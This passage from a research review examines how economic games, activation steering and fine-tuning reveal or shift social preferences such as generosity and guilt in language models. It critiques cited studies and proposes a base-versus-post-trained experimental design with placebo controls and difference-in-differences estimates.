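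A simpler explanation is that training may have pushed the model towards larger numbers in general. All the prompts asked for a single whole number, and in every game a larger number meant a larger gift, contribution, investment or minimum acceptable offer. This push would have looked prosocial in the first three cases and would also have raised the responder's minimum.

Zhang and colleagues tried to rule this out with three reasoning puzzles that also have whole-number answers. One asks the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more. Steering hardly changed the answers, so it doesn't push every number up. But each puzzle has one correct answer, and a model confident in its answer, right or wrong, might keep it under steering that easily moves a gift from 20 to 40. A better placebo would be a choice that has no correct answer and involves no other person,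 such as how much of $100 to put into a risky investment.

They did steer the model on an investment choice that affects nobody else, and on a choice between money now and money later. They treated these as further applications of the direction, not as placebos, and describe the results as consistent with evidence that people's preferences in different economic domains are correlated. If steering changes how much the model invests when nobody else is affected, the direction can't be purely social. It might reflect a mixture of preferences, or a tendency to put more money into whatever the question is about.

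The features suggest that the direction partly encodes particular answers. One promotes the words "split" and "50", and another promotes "zero". In the generous and selfish prompts, changing the features associated with such strategies shifted the gifts substantially, while changing emotion features had almost no effect. A model could use features like these to act on a preference for fairness, but they would also be enough to produce a stock answer without one.

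A simple way to test for a bias towards larger numbers would be to ask the model how much it would keep, because a more generous answer would then be a smaller number. Zhang and colleagues also varied how much each dollar passed was worth to the recipient, and generous steering made the model pass more of its $100 both when that value was $4 and when it was $0.25. Gifts clustered near $20 in the first case and $80 in the second would suggest a preference for equal payoffs, while gifts of $50 in both would suggest a habit of answering "half".

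## What stability across contexts means and how far models show it

If training has changed a model's social preference, the new preference should predict its choices wherever the same motives apply, not only in the games researchers tested. "Stability" can mean several things, and a model can have one kind without the others.

| Kind of stability | What researchers change | What a fixed preference predicts |
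|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing; they ask the same question again | The same answer, apart from noise |
| Irrelevant changes | The order of options, labels, phrasing or language | No shift in the answers |
| New games | The rules and payoffs, with the same motives at stake | Different choices that the same weights predict |
| Persistence | They instruct the model to act otherwise, or train it further | Some pull back towards the original choices |

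The easiest test of stability for a model to pass is being asked the same question repeatedly. At a sampling temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, regardless of what produced that answer. At higher temperatures, the spread of its answers mostly reflects the noise parameter, λ.

It is hard to decide which changes should count as irrelevant. Swapping the labels on two options gives nobody a reason to choose differently. Replacing ten dollars with ten litres of water might give someone a reason, since the recipient could need water more than money. Translating a game leaves the payoffs the same, but the new language may bring different customs to mind.

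The same social preferences often lead to different choices in different games. Suppose a player has a guilt weight, β, of 0.3 and no other social motive. She gives nothing in an ordinary dictator game, where giving is worthwhile only if β exceeds 0.5. But she returns cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma worked through earlier, where the threshold is about 0.19.

Persistence is the hardest to interpret, because post-training teaches models to follow instructions. A model that keeps all the money when instructed to be selfish may only be following that instruction.

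### Changed choices and constant answers

A player can also change her choice within one game while her preferences stay the same. Someone who rewards kindness and punishes unkindness will cooperate with one partner but not with another. A selfish player in a trust game can start or stop investing simply because new information changes her beliefs about her partner.

A change of context can also change what an act means. A person who gives a stranger half of a windfall may see no reason to give a bank half of her savings. Her preference may always have depended on who the recipient was and where the money came from. That explanation is useful only if researchers specify those conditions before they see the choices, because otherwise they could add a condition after every surprising result and count any pattern of answers as stable.

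Constant answers can also be misleading. Cook and colleagues call their models' preferences consistent partly because the share the models gave did not depend on the size of the pot. The function they fitted predicts this, since doubling the pot doubles every term and leaves the best share unchanged, but a model that always answers "half" would also pass this test.

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on two versions of the centipede game. Two players alternate for up to six moves. On each move, a player either passes or ends the game by taking 75% of the growing pot. If the last mover passes, both players get nothing in one version and equal shares in the other. A selfish last mover takes the money in both versions, but one who strongly dislikes being ahead might pass in the equal-shares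 version.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 responded to this difference. It always passed in the version with the fair ending, and became much more likely to take the money in the second half of the other version. Most of the models played the two versions similarly. For those that took the money at nearly every turn, self-interest predicts this. But GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B each had less than a 23% chance of passing a comprehension test on the rules. If a model has misunderstood the game, consistent play is weak evidence of its preferences.

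### How stable people are

People's social preferences aren't perfectly stable either, so perfect stability is too strict a standard for models. Einwiller and colleagues cite an analysis of many dictator experiments in which people gave away a smaller share of larger amounts, and anonymity also affected giving. List's experiment, described earlier, showed how much a single extra option can change giving.

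People also respond to how a game ends. In the experiment that Saponara and colleagues used as their human benchmark, 164 people played the centipede game with the zero ending and 162 played it with the fair one. The prospect of a fair ending led people to cooperate more than was in their self-interest.

Some stability remains despite these changes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) notes that researchers trust the standard measures when used on people because the scores are reliable and predict behaviour when money is at stake. The link between social value orientation and cooperation in the centipede game, mentioned earlier, is one example.

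Predictions of people's choices from one game to another are far from perfect. In van Leeuwen and Alger's held-out games, the best specification beat the assumption of self-interest by only about ten percentage points. A language model whose fitted weights gave a similar improvement in a new game would be roughly as predictable as people, although the figure depends on the games.

Stability also depends on whether researchers compare levels or rankings. If everyone gives ten dollars less when nobody is watching, the level of giving falls but the ranking stays the same, and the correlation between the two occasions is perfect. A single model can't be ranked on its own. Researchers can rank several models, or several characters that one model plays, but neither is quite the same as ranking people.

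These four studies tested only models that had already been through post-training. Any stability in these models may have come from pretraining, post-training or both. Cook and colleagues included OLMo 2, whose developer publishes earlier checkpoints, so other researchers could run the same tests on its base model.

### Asking the same question in another way

Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game and gave each one to eight models ten times. They then varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku almost always stayed close to an even split. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 Mini were much more erratic, and Gemini gave away more when the prompt said "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin".

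No plausible social preference would depend on whether "bitcoin" is written out or abbreviated. Gemini also became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people become less generous. Gemini's change with the amount is easier to reconcile with a preference, because each extra dollar may matter less to someone who already has plenty.

System prompts unrelated to dividing money still affected how much models gave. DeepSeek's long prompt for its chat assistant made several models more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini, while the prompt for Claude made little difference. A researcher who tests a model with an empty system prompt may therefore measure a different level of giving from the one users encounter.

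The published distributions combine the ten wordings with the ten repetitions of each. Suppose one model always gives half under five wordings and nothing under the other five, while another chooses between half and nothing at random each time, with equal probability. Their pooled answers would look the same, even though only the first model is sensitive to wording and repeats its answer when the wording stays the same. Reporting the variation within each wording separately from the variation between wordings would distinguish the two models.

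Saponara and colleagues tested the order of options using the social value orientation measure. Respondents make six choices, each from nine ways of allocating points, and receive a score in degrees:

angle = arctan((average points for the other − 50) ÷ (average points for oneself − 50))

Scores from about −12° to 22° count as individualistic, and those from 22° to 57° as cooperative. When the researchers listed the options in reverse, the scores fell on average. Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 Nano became less prosocial, but GPT-5.4 became more prosocial.

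Some of this may come from ties. One of the six questions gives the respondent 85 points whatever she chooses and the other person anything from 15 to 85. A completely selfish respondent is indifferent, so she might pick the first option. If she does, her score would be 7.8° with the options in their usual order and −7.8° with the order reversed. In another question, two options tie for the largest total, one giving 88 points to oneself and 63 to the other person, and one giving the reverse. If someone who cares only about the total picks whichever of these comes first, reversing the order raises her score from about 41° to 49°.

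Reversing the order of the options could therefore lower one person's score by about 16 degrees and raise another's by about 8 without any change in their weights. The answers to each question would show whether models switched only where a tie was plausible. If they also switched when doing so lost them points, the order affected more than how they broke ties.

The researchers also compared asking a model to choose as a participant with asking it to predict a participant's choice. Scores were higher on average for the predictions. With the options in their usual order, GPT-5.4 was self-interested when choosing and prosocial when predicting. This is weaker evidence of instability because choosing and predicting are different tasks, and a selfish person can correctly predict that someone else will be generous.

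None of the four studies translated its games, so they leave open how far a change of language would affect the answers.

### Disguising the dictator game

Cook and colleagues went further and changed the story around the payoffs. They tested Mistral v0.3 (7 billion parameters), OLMo 2 (13 billion), three versions of Phi 4 (14 billion), two versions of Mistral Small (24 billion) and Gemma 3 (27 billion). They also ran a few tests on Llama 4 Scout (about 109 billion) and Maverick (about 400 billion). In the plain dictator game, Gemma 3 gave nothing and Maverick gave little, which made them the exceptions to the even splits described earlier.

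The plain game came in three forms. The model divided money with the user, played "Player A" against "Player B", or advised Player A. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 16% when playing with the user and 44% when playing as Player A, but recommended about 1% when advising. Llama 4 Scout offered about 45% in both of the forms where it played, and also recommended about 1%.

Cook and colleagues take this as evidence that a model's role strongly influences its behavior. But only the adviser's prompt included the information that Player A wanted as many points as possible, and an offer near zero is good advice for someone with that goal. The gap between 16% and 44% is harder to dismiss, since neither of those prompts includes a goal. However, the recipient also changed between them, from an anonymous player to the person writing the prompt.

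Some models also seem to have mistaken the game for an ultimatum game. In these prompts the recipient could reject an offer, but the giver would then keep the whole pot, so a rejection couldn't hurt the giver. Phi 4 still defended an offer of 40% partly by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Some of the even splits that the fitted function treats as inequality aversion may therefore have been attempts to avoid rejection.

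The disguised versions kept the giver's payoffs but presented the gift as a discount. In one, a traveller can sell leftover yen to a friend or an acquaintance below the market rate, and in another, a landlord can reduce a tenant's rent. Cook and colleagues ran two versions of each disguise. The table shows approximate offers, as a percentage of the total, when the prompt did not ask for reasons.

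| Model | Playing Player A | Advising Player A | Currency exchange | Rent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 54 | 53 | 39 and 15 | 22 and 6 |
| Phi 4 | 45 | 52 | 53 and 37 | 16 and 6 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 47 | 35 | 13 and 24 | 26 and 28 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 44 | 30 | 16 and 31 | 23 and 23 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 13 and 12 |

Most offers fell, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing when the story became a foreign-exchange trade with an institutional buyer. But Phi 4 still offered about half in one currency version, and Gemma 3 gave more in the rent versions than in the plain game. The ranking of the models also changed. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 recommended the largest gifts as advisers, but in one rent version they offered the smallest reductions.

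A change of this kind doesn't necessarily mean that the models' preferences are unstable. Cook and colleagues point out that people also give less when the recipient is more distant, and few people would expect a trader to hand half of a position to an institution. One of the rent prompts asked how large a reduction the landlord was likely to offer, so the answer was a prediction about someone else rather than a choice.

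Comparing a best friend with an acquaintance is more informative, because little else changes between the two prompts. The discounts differed by about two percentage points or less in all five models. If the offers reflected concern for the recipient, the best friend should probably have got a better price. Asking OLMo 2 for its reasons changed its discount much more, from about 39% to 17%.

Cook and colleagues suspect that the disguises work partly because the models no longer recognise a textbook experiment. The written reasoning they examined supports this, but the disguises also change the recipient, the source of the money and the social distance between the parties. An unfamiliar story about two strangers sharing a windfall would test whether recognition matters without changing these other factors.

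For comparison, the same study also estimated patience from models' decisions to accept or refuse job offers. Cook and colleagues measured it as a discount factor, the value a model places on a dollar in the next period relative to a dollar now. They then posed the same problem as a story about payments for a financial asset. For Mistral Small 3.1, the estimated factor was about 0.18 in the asset story and 0.64 in the job story. For Phi 4, it was higher in the asset story, at 0.58, than in the job story, at 0.20. Since the two stories pose the same problem, none of these estimates describes a general level of patience in either model.

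### Instructions and steering against the default

Cook and colleagues also gave their models 60 invented identities, such as a 54-year-old secretary from Dallas. The identities explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% in the other models tested this way. The other models' preference for fairness therefore looks persistent. But being a secretary gives nobody a clear reason to keep more money, so the identities barely tested whether the models would resist an instruction to be selfish.

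Other prompts described the preference directly. Saponara and colleagues told models which choices a real person had made on the social value orientation measure and instructed them to act accordingly. The more prosocial the profile, the less likely the models generally were to end the centipede game early. On average, their play moved 25% closer to people's play in the game with the zero ending and 36% closer in the game with the fair ending. Without these profiles, a model's own social value orientation score did not predict its play.

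The models could therefore make choices that fit a described preference, but researchers could infer little from the models' own scores about how they would play. Post-training may improve a model's ability to follow a profile without changing its default preferences.

Cook and colleagues intervened more directly by steering the models' internal activity, much as Zhang and colleagues did. They derived the steering direction from pairs of prompts in which, for example, one prompt described the model as "rationally optimizing" and the other described it as "fair and equitable". All these prompts used the foreign-exchange story, but the steering also moved offers in the plain dictator game towards zero or half. Even Gemma 3 made more equal offers under extreme steering settings.

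The shared effect suggests that the models process the two stories in partly similar ways, although they answer them differently. It is weaker evidence about whether preferences persist, because enough interference with a model's activity would probably change any preference, just as a drug can change a person's. The amount of steering needed to change a preference would be more informative, but the strength settings aren't on a common scale across models.

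Further training can also shift choices. Lu and colleagues changed GPT-4o's fitted weights by training it on only 400 solved games. None of the four studies here trained its models further to test whether their original preferences would resist change or return.

### From isolated choices to repeated dilemmas

Predicting choices in new games is the most demanding of these tests, and Abels and colleagues designed their study around it. They compared what three models chose in 15 standard or purpose-built preference tests with how the same models played three social dilemmas. The models were Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), Muse Glimmer (30 billion) and Qwen 3.8 (27 billion).

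In the public goods game, two players decided how many tokens to contribute. In the collective-risk dilemma, they risked losing part of what they kept if their joint contribution fell below a threshold. In the common-pool game, they drew on a shared resource that could collapse. Each game lasted one to five rounds and had consequences for the environment. A script controlled the partner, and the prompt included the script's rule, so differences in beliefs about the partner should have had little effect on choices.

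The researchers described preferences in all the tasks with one utility function. Apart from a scaling constant, it is

*U* = *m* · [(1 − *a*) · own + *a* · other] − *g* · |own − other| + *v* · environment

The weight on money is *m*, and *a* is the share of that weight that goes to the other player. The weight *g* measures aversion to inequality in either direction, and *v* is the weight on the environment. The weights satisfy *m* + |*g*| + *v* = 1. A player with a negative *g* likes inequality.

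They called the full method the Preference-Behavior Model, because it also estimates how imperfectly a player pursues these preferences. In each round a player chose a number from 0 to 10, and the probability of each choice was

*P* = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · *p*<sub>far</sub> + ω · *p*<sub>near</sub>] + ε ÷ 11

Here *p*<sub>far</sub> is the probability if the player plans to the end of the game, and *p*<sub>near</sub> is the probability if she considers only the current round. The parameter ω is the chance of planning only one round ahead, and ε is the chance of a lapse, in which she picks one of the 11 numbers at random. Other parameters describe how heavily she discounts later rounds, how closely her choices follow the values of the options, and how inclined she is to repeat her last move.

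A method that ignores planning might mistake a selfish player for an altruist. Suppose that each token a player contributes returns 0.6 tokens to her and 0.8 to her partner, and that the partner copies her contribution from the previous round. By contributing a token, she loses 0.4 tokens now and gains 0.8 in the next round. A selfish player who plans ahead therefore contributes everything until the final round and then nothing. Two other players with the same selfish preference never contribute: one who considers only the current round, and one who values the next round less than half as much as the current one.

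When the models had no instruction about priorities, the preference tests and the games gave conflicting results. In the tests, all three models put about equal weight on their own and the other person's money, but in every game the estimated share for the other player was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games. Aversion to inequality was close to zero in both settings, whereas Cook and colleagues estimated a strong aversion for other models. Part of that difference may arise because the function Cook and colleagues fitted has no term for altruism, so it can account for generosity only as a dislike of inequality.

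The difference between tests and games greatly affects behaviour. In the public goods game, a contributed token always returned more than half a token to each player. Someone who valued both players' money equally and ignored the environment should therefore contribute everything whenever both earned money at the same rate. Muse and Qwen instead earned a lot for themselves and left their partners with little.

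Abels and colleagues checked whether difficulty with planning could explain the gap by looking only at final rounds, when there is nothing left to plan. The models still earned more for themselves than their answers to the preference tests predicted. But the tests and games also differed in other ways. The recipient in the tests was passive, whereas the partner in a game might have contributed nothing. Because the utility function has no term for reciprocity, withholding money from an uncooperative partner could look like a lack of altruism. Environmental choices in the tests often involved donating to a charity or retiring emission permits, while the games reported an abstract environmental outcome.

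This mismatch is related to the difference between stated preferences, which a model reports, and revealed preferences, which its choices imply. For example, the antisocial Qwen model that Kumar and colleagues trained reported less trust in people but sent a stranger more money. In the results here, both sides of the comparison are choices, so even a measure based on choices may not predict what a model does in a richer setting.

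Predictions from one game to another were more successful, but they came from models that had been given explicit instructions. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 descriptions of priorities, such as caring only about one's own money or only about the environment, and 23 of them corresponded to definite weights. For these, the correlation between intended and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the preference tests.

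Estimates of *a* from the games closely matched extreme instructions. The average estimate was 0.05 when the description gave no weight to the other player's money and 0.93 when it gave all the monetary weight to the other player. Smaller differences in the instructions were less clear in the estimates. Intended weights on money of one third and one half produced estimates of 0.47 and 0.48.

The same instruction could also produce different estimates in different games. A model told to care only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. Its priorities may have changed between games, or the common-pool game may reveal them poorly. Restraint in that game can protect both the environment and a player's own earnings, so the same choice can fit different weights.

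To test prediction, the researchers applied all the parameters fitted in one game to another without adjustment. They compared the results with a benchmark that was given the instructed priorities and almost always chose the best action for them. In most cases, including every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma, the transferred parameters predicted the exact choice at least as accurately as the benchmark. They were somewhat less accurate for Qwen in the common-pool game, and for Muse when parameters from the common-pool game were applied to the public goods game. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma best predicted choices in the other two games, for all three models and on all six measures of accuracy.

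The transferred parameters also gave higher probabilities than the benchmark did to the choices that models made. This advantage is less impressive because the benchmark gave its predicted choices probabilities close to 1, so it scored very poorly whenever a model chose something else.

These results show that a model's play in one dilemma can help predict its play in another. But the prompt for every game repeated the same description of what to care about, so the stability may have come from the prompt rather than from a preference of the model's own.

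The estimates without instructions are better evidence on that point, and they are mixed. All three models put almost no weight on the other player's money in any of the games, even though the rules were quite different. Their environmental weight was less consistent, close to zero for all three in the common-pool game but higher in the collective-risk dilemma. Each game had only one wording, so even the consistent result might not hold under the kind of change that moved Mistral Small 3.1 from 44% to 16%.

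## How to test for an installed preference against a base model

Lu and colleagues trained their moral agent on the choices of a player who feels no guilt, yet its fitted guilt weight, β, was still 0.44 afterwards, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4o before the training. The remaining guilt may come from OpenAI's earlier post-training, or the agent may have learned it from the new examples, in some of which the recommended choice is to return cooperation. More tests on GPT-4o can't settle the question, because OpenAI has not released its base model. A laboratory could settle it by giving the same training to an open-weight base model and to its post-trained version.

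### The versions to compare

The experiment needs nine versions of one model. For a model such as OLMo 3, the developer has released three of them: the base model, the SFT checkpoint and the checkpoint after preference optimisation. Researchers make the other six by fine-tuning the base model and the preference-optimised checkpoint separately on each of three sets of examples, one rational, one moral and one placebo.

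The first step is to check that each released checkpoint was trained from the one it is compared with. Liu and colleagues point out that InternLM2's developer published two pretrained models. The developer built the SFT checkpoint on one and gave the second additional pretraining, so comparing the SFT checkpoint with the second would mix the effects of pretraining and post-training.

Each example can follow Lu and colleagues' format, with a prisoner's dilemma, a step-by-step solution and an answer such as "1|0|0". That answer means cooperating when moving first and defecting when moving second, whatever the other player did. The rational and moral sets should use the same 400 games and differ only in their solutions. Lu and colleagues selected most of the games separately for each agent, so the payoffs may also have differed between their two training sets.

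A selfish second mover always defects in a prisoner's dilemma, so every rational solution ends in "0|0", and a model can learn that ending without comparing payoffs. Lu and colleagues' self-interested agent never returned cooperation, which could reflect either a selfish preference or this shortcut. Testing the agent on games in which the second mover earns more by returning cooperation would distinguish the two.

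Placebo fine-tuning gives a model the same kind of practice without the preference. The placebo examples contain the same games, restate the payoffs and work through sums of the same length, but the correct move in each depends on something irrelevant, such as which option's label comes first in the alphabet. If researchers assign the labels at random, cooperating will be the correct move about half the time.

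A model trained on the moral set might still learn only how common cooperation is in the answers. To test for this, the laboratory could shuffle the moral answers among the games and train another copy on them. Cooperation would be as common in the shuffled answers as before, but it would no longer depend on the payoffs. Shuffling would not help with the rational set, because every answer in it ends in "0|0".

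All versions should receive the same neutral system prompt during testing. Lu and colleagues' moral training examples stated the Kantian weight in the system prompt, so a model that sees the weight again in a test may just be following an instruction. Giving the preference-optimised checkpoint a prompt that describes the moral preference, without fine-tuning it, would add another comparison for little extra work. When Lu and colleagues tried such prompts on GPT-4o, cooperation was high under both the rational and the moral description, and it did not respond to payoffs as the two utility functions require.

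| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint and base model | The developer's example answers |
| Preference-optimised and SFT checkpoints | The later stage of post-training |
| Placebo fine-tune and its starting model | Any further training in this format |
| Moral and placebo fine-tunes of the same model | The content of the moral solutions |
| Moral and rational fine-tunes of the same model | The choice of utility function, with games and format held constant |
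| Effect of moral content on the post-trained model and on the base model | How far the effect depends on earlier post-training |

With GPT-4o, a laboratory could compare the moral, rational and placebo fine-tunes, but not make any of the comparisons that involve a base model.

### Rules, beliefs and new games

Before fitting weights, the laboratory should check that each version understands the rules. It could ask, for example, how many points each player gets if the first cooperates and the second defects. The base model will probably do worst, partly because it has had no practice at answering questions. The placebo fine-tune is a better comparison for the moral fine-tune because both have learned the answer format. If some versions fail, the laboratory should check whether its results hold on the games that every version understands.

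With open weights, the laboratory can also read a model's choices directly from its probabilities, as Shapira and colleagues did. Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the logit rule that converts a model's internal scores into these probabilities is the same one economists fit to people's choices, with the sampling temperature in place of λ. This method requires an immediate one-word answer, so the laboratory should also let the models write out their reasoning.

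Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investments. The models reliably preferred higher returns and lower risk, and ranked the options consistently. But reordering the options, or adding a clearly worse third one, could change how strongly they favoured one of the original two. Such a change affects the final choice mainly when a model is close to indifferent, and those choices reveal the most about its preference weights. The laboratory should therefore present every game with its options in each order and average the results.

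Beliefs about the other player should be measured separately, because training can change them unexpectedly. Lu and colleagues trained both of their agents on solutions that assumed the other player would cooperate 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after cooperation and 11% after defection. After training, the self-interested agent's stated beliefs for these three cases averaged 50%, 50% and 46%, while the moral agent's averaged 85%, 80% and 17%. The moral agent's beliefs resemble its own cooperation rates of 98%, 89% and 6%, which makes its Kantian weight hard to estimate.

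The laboratory should ask about a model's beliefs in a separate conversation, so that the model can't adjust its answers to justify a move it has just made. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) describes a more elaborate method. Researchers show the model a few past interactions, ask for a prediction, and use it to generate the interactions they show next. They repeat this until the predictions settle. Beliefs measured this way predicted how GPT-4.1 behaved in separate one-shot trust games.

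Another approach is to fix the model's beliefs by telling it exactly how its partner will play, as Abels and colleagues did. Researchers can run each game with and without this information. If the moral and placebo fine-tunes behave differently only without it, the training probably changed their beliefs about how others will play.

The new games should be ones in which different utility functions predict different choices. In the games below, the first player has cooperated, and the second can either cooperate too or defect, which leaves the first with nothing. If both players defect, each gets 20 points.

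| Second player | Return for 80 each, or exploit for 100 | Return for 48 each, or exploit for 100 | Return for 30 each, or exploit for 100 | Return for 80 each, or exploit for 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Exploits | Exploits | Exploits | Returns |
| Guilt weight of 0.6 | Returns | Returns | Exploits | Returns |
| Kantian weight of 0.5 | Returns | Exploits | Exploits | Returns |
| Always returns cooperation | Returns | Returns | Returns | Returns |
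| Never returns cooperation | Exploits | Exploits | Exploits | Exploits |

No two rows are the same, so these four games would identify a player who never made mistakes. Identifying noisy players would require many more games, with payoffs far enough apart for the predicted choices to stand out from the errors.

Two of Lu and colleagues' games give a comparison of this kind. In the game described earlier, mutual cooperation earned only 45 points each, and *homo moralis* with a Kantian weight of 0.5 should exploit. The moral agent returned cooperation in only 32% of its answers, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. In the other game, mutual cooperation earned 55 points each and the agent always returned cooperation, although *homo moralis* should still have exploited under both the beliefs in the training examples and the agent's stated beliefs. The agent's choices changed with the payoffs, but not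 as its training weight predicts. Its choices may have depended only on the universalised payoffs, where exploitation averages 50 points, or they may have reflected some guilt retained from GPT-4o.

### Testing the method before the model

The next step is *parameter recovery*, which tests whether the fitting procedure can find weights that the researchers already know. They simulate players with known values of α, β, κ and λ, have them play the same games, and fit the utility function to their choices. If the fitted weights are far from the known ones, the procedure can't support a claim about a real model.

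A simulation can also show how assuming the wrong beliefs affects the fit. In the earlier worked example, a selfish player with GPT-4o's optimistic beliefs cooperates when she moves first. A fit using the pessimistic beliefs instead could account for her cooperation only by adding noise or raising another weight.

The same method could help explain why Lu and colleagues' self-interested agent had a fitted κ of 0.17. They could simulate a selfish player with the agent's stated beliefs and check whether the fitted κ is again about 0.17. They should also simulate players who follow fixed rules, because the fitting procedure will produce weights for them too.

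Before training begins, the laboratory should publish its games, its rules for excluding answers and the expected direction of each effect. Shapira and colleagues always ran their one-sided tests in the direction of whichever kind of model had won. Choosing the direction afterwards makes the reported p-value half what it should be. That hardly matters when base models win 213 of 235 comparisons, but it could decide the result of a study with seven lineages.

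After training, the laboratory fits the moral utility function's weights on some games and compares likelihoods on the others. All the answers to one game must go on the same side of the split. The moral utility function should give the held-out choices a higher likelihood than each of three alternatives: pure self-interest, the best fixed rule, and a forecast that the model will choose as it did before fine-tuning.

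Another test, adapted from Abels and colleagues, is to fix κ at its training value of 0.5 and α and β at zero, and estimate only the noise. If freely estimated weights predict new choices much better than these fixed weights, the model has learned something other than the intended preference. Abels and colleagues made this comparison for models with written instructions, and the free weights predicted better on all six of their measures.

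Training towards several values of κ would strengthen the evidence. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model towards several levels of risk tolerance and report that its choices closely matched those levels. A laboratory could train separate copies of a model with κ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the fitted weights rose with the trained values, a vague tendency to act morally would be unlikely to explain the result.

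Finally, the laboratory should repeat the games with different wording, partners, histories and languages, without refitting the weights. When it tests the effect of history, it should give every version the same record of past rounds, since versions that play against copies of themselves would create different records. Liu and colleagues used seven scripted patterns of play at three lengths, plus an empty record, for 22 conditions in total. A native speaker should check each translation, and the laboratory should repeat the comprehension test in each new language.

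### The main estimate

For each fitted weight θ, the main estimate is

*D* = [θ(post-trained, moral) − θ(post-trained, placebo)] − [θ(base, moral) − θ(base, placebo)]

Each bracket gives the effect of the moral content on one starting model. *D* is the gap between the two effects, which economists call a difference in differences. For the noise parameter, λ, the calculation uses logarithms so that equal proportional changes, such as a fall from 8 to 4 and a fall from 2 to 1, count equally. The numbers in this table are invented.

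| Starting model | Fine-tuning | κ | β | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 0.02 | 0.05 | 12 |
| Base | Placebo | 0.05 | 0.10 | 8 |
| Base | Moral | 0.30 | 0.12 | 4 |
| Post-trained | None | 0.04 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Post-trained | Placebo | 0.06 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Post-trained | Moral | 0.41 | 0.35 | 2 |

The moral content raises κ by 0.25 in the base model and by 0.35 in the post-trained model, so *D* is 0.10. Most of the effect occurs without earlier post-training. If the increase were 0.30 in both models, *D* would be zero even though the training had worked on both. The laboratory should therefore report both effects as well as *D*.

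For β, the effects are +0.02 and −0.15, which gives a *D* of −0.17. After moral fine-tuning, the guilt weight is 0.12 in the base model and 0.35 in the post-trained model. Since both models were fine-tuned on the same examples, most of the remaining guilt weight in the post-trained model would come from its earlier post-training. This comparison isn't possible with GPT-4o.

The noise parameter halves in the base model and falls by a third in the post-trained one. The changes in its logarithm are −0.69 and −0.41, so *D* is about 0.29. The base model's choices would become more consistent as well as more Kantian, and a change in its cooperation rate could reflect both.

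A laboratory with only the post-trained model and no placebo would see β fall from 0.60 to 0.35. It might attribute the whole drop to the moral content, although the placebo alone lowers β by 0.10. It would also conclude that noise had not changed, because λ is 2 both before and after moral fine-tuning.

### What counts as one observation

Fine-tuning the same model on the same examples can give different results, as happened with the gifts from Kumar and colleagues' antisocial model. Even thousands of answers from one fine-tuned checkpoint are therefore evidence about only one training run.

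Lu and colleagues calculated their standard errors by resampling test sessions, so these don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. The self-interested agent's training examples were generated with κ set to zero, but its fitted κ is 0.17 with a standard error of 0.01, a difference of about 17 standard errors. The training or the fit may have gone wrong even though the standard error is small.

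In the invented example, suppose the laboratory trains each fine-tuned version five times and κ has a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs. The average of five runs then has a standard error of 0.036. The effect in the base model is the difference between two such averages, so its standard error is 0.051, and the effect of 0.25 is clearly different from zero. *D* is calculated from four averages and has a standard error of 0.072, so a *D* of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. Twenty runs per version would halve that standard error. This should be feasible for a small model, since each run uses only 400 short examples.

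More runs within one lineage can't show that the result holds in others. In Liu and colleagues' data, differences between lineages account for about 91% of the variation in how SFT changed public goods contributions, and differences between payoff settings for only 9%. Adding payoff settings would do little to make up for having only seven lineages. Liu and colleagues repeated each game five times, but with the same released checkpoints, so the repetitions capture random variation between games, not between training runs.

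With seven lineages, a simple count of directions is good evidence only if nearly all of them move the same way. If training had no consistent effect, each lineage would be equally likely to move either way, giving 128 equally likely patterns. Seven of these have exactly six lineages moving in the predicted direction, and one has all seven. The chance of at least six moving as predicted is 8/128, or about 6%, and the chance of all seven doing so is under 1%. Both chances double if the laboratory did not predict the direction in advance.

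This calculation also assumes that the lineages are independent, but two lineages from the same developer could agree because of similar training methods. In Liu and colleagues' set, the Allen Institute for AI released the post-trained checkpoints of both OLMo and Tülu, and Hugging Face released those of both SmolLM2 and Zephyr.

Counting related models separately can exaggerate the evidence much more. Shapira and colleagues' 120 pairs of models come from 23 families, and Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 comparisons. The reported probability of getting the result by chance, below 10<sup>−40</sup>, was calculated as if every comparison were independent. But base models won most of the comparisons in each of the seven largest families, which is still good evidence when each family is counted once.

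### Whether a base model has a preference to compare

A critic could object that a base model has no preference of its own, and that its fitted β is only an average over the characters the prompts elicit. On this view, β could rise from 0.30 to 0.54 after post-training without any character's preference changing.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the base model's average as a preference, but researchers can still compare distributions. They could write a few hundred short introductions describing different people and situations, and place each one before every game. Fitting the weights separately for each introduction would give a distribution of types for the base model, and repeating this with the same introductions would give one for each of the other versions.

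In an invented case, half of the introductions lead the base model to play selfishly (β = 0) and half lead it to play guiltily (β = 0.6), so the average β is 0.30. After post-training, 10% produce selfish play and 90% produce guilty play, which raises the average to 0.54. Post-training has made an existing type more common without creating a new one. It would be better evidence of a new preference if most introductions produced a β of 0.9, which was absent from the base model.

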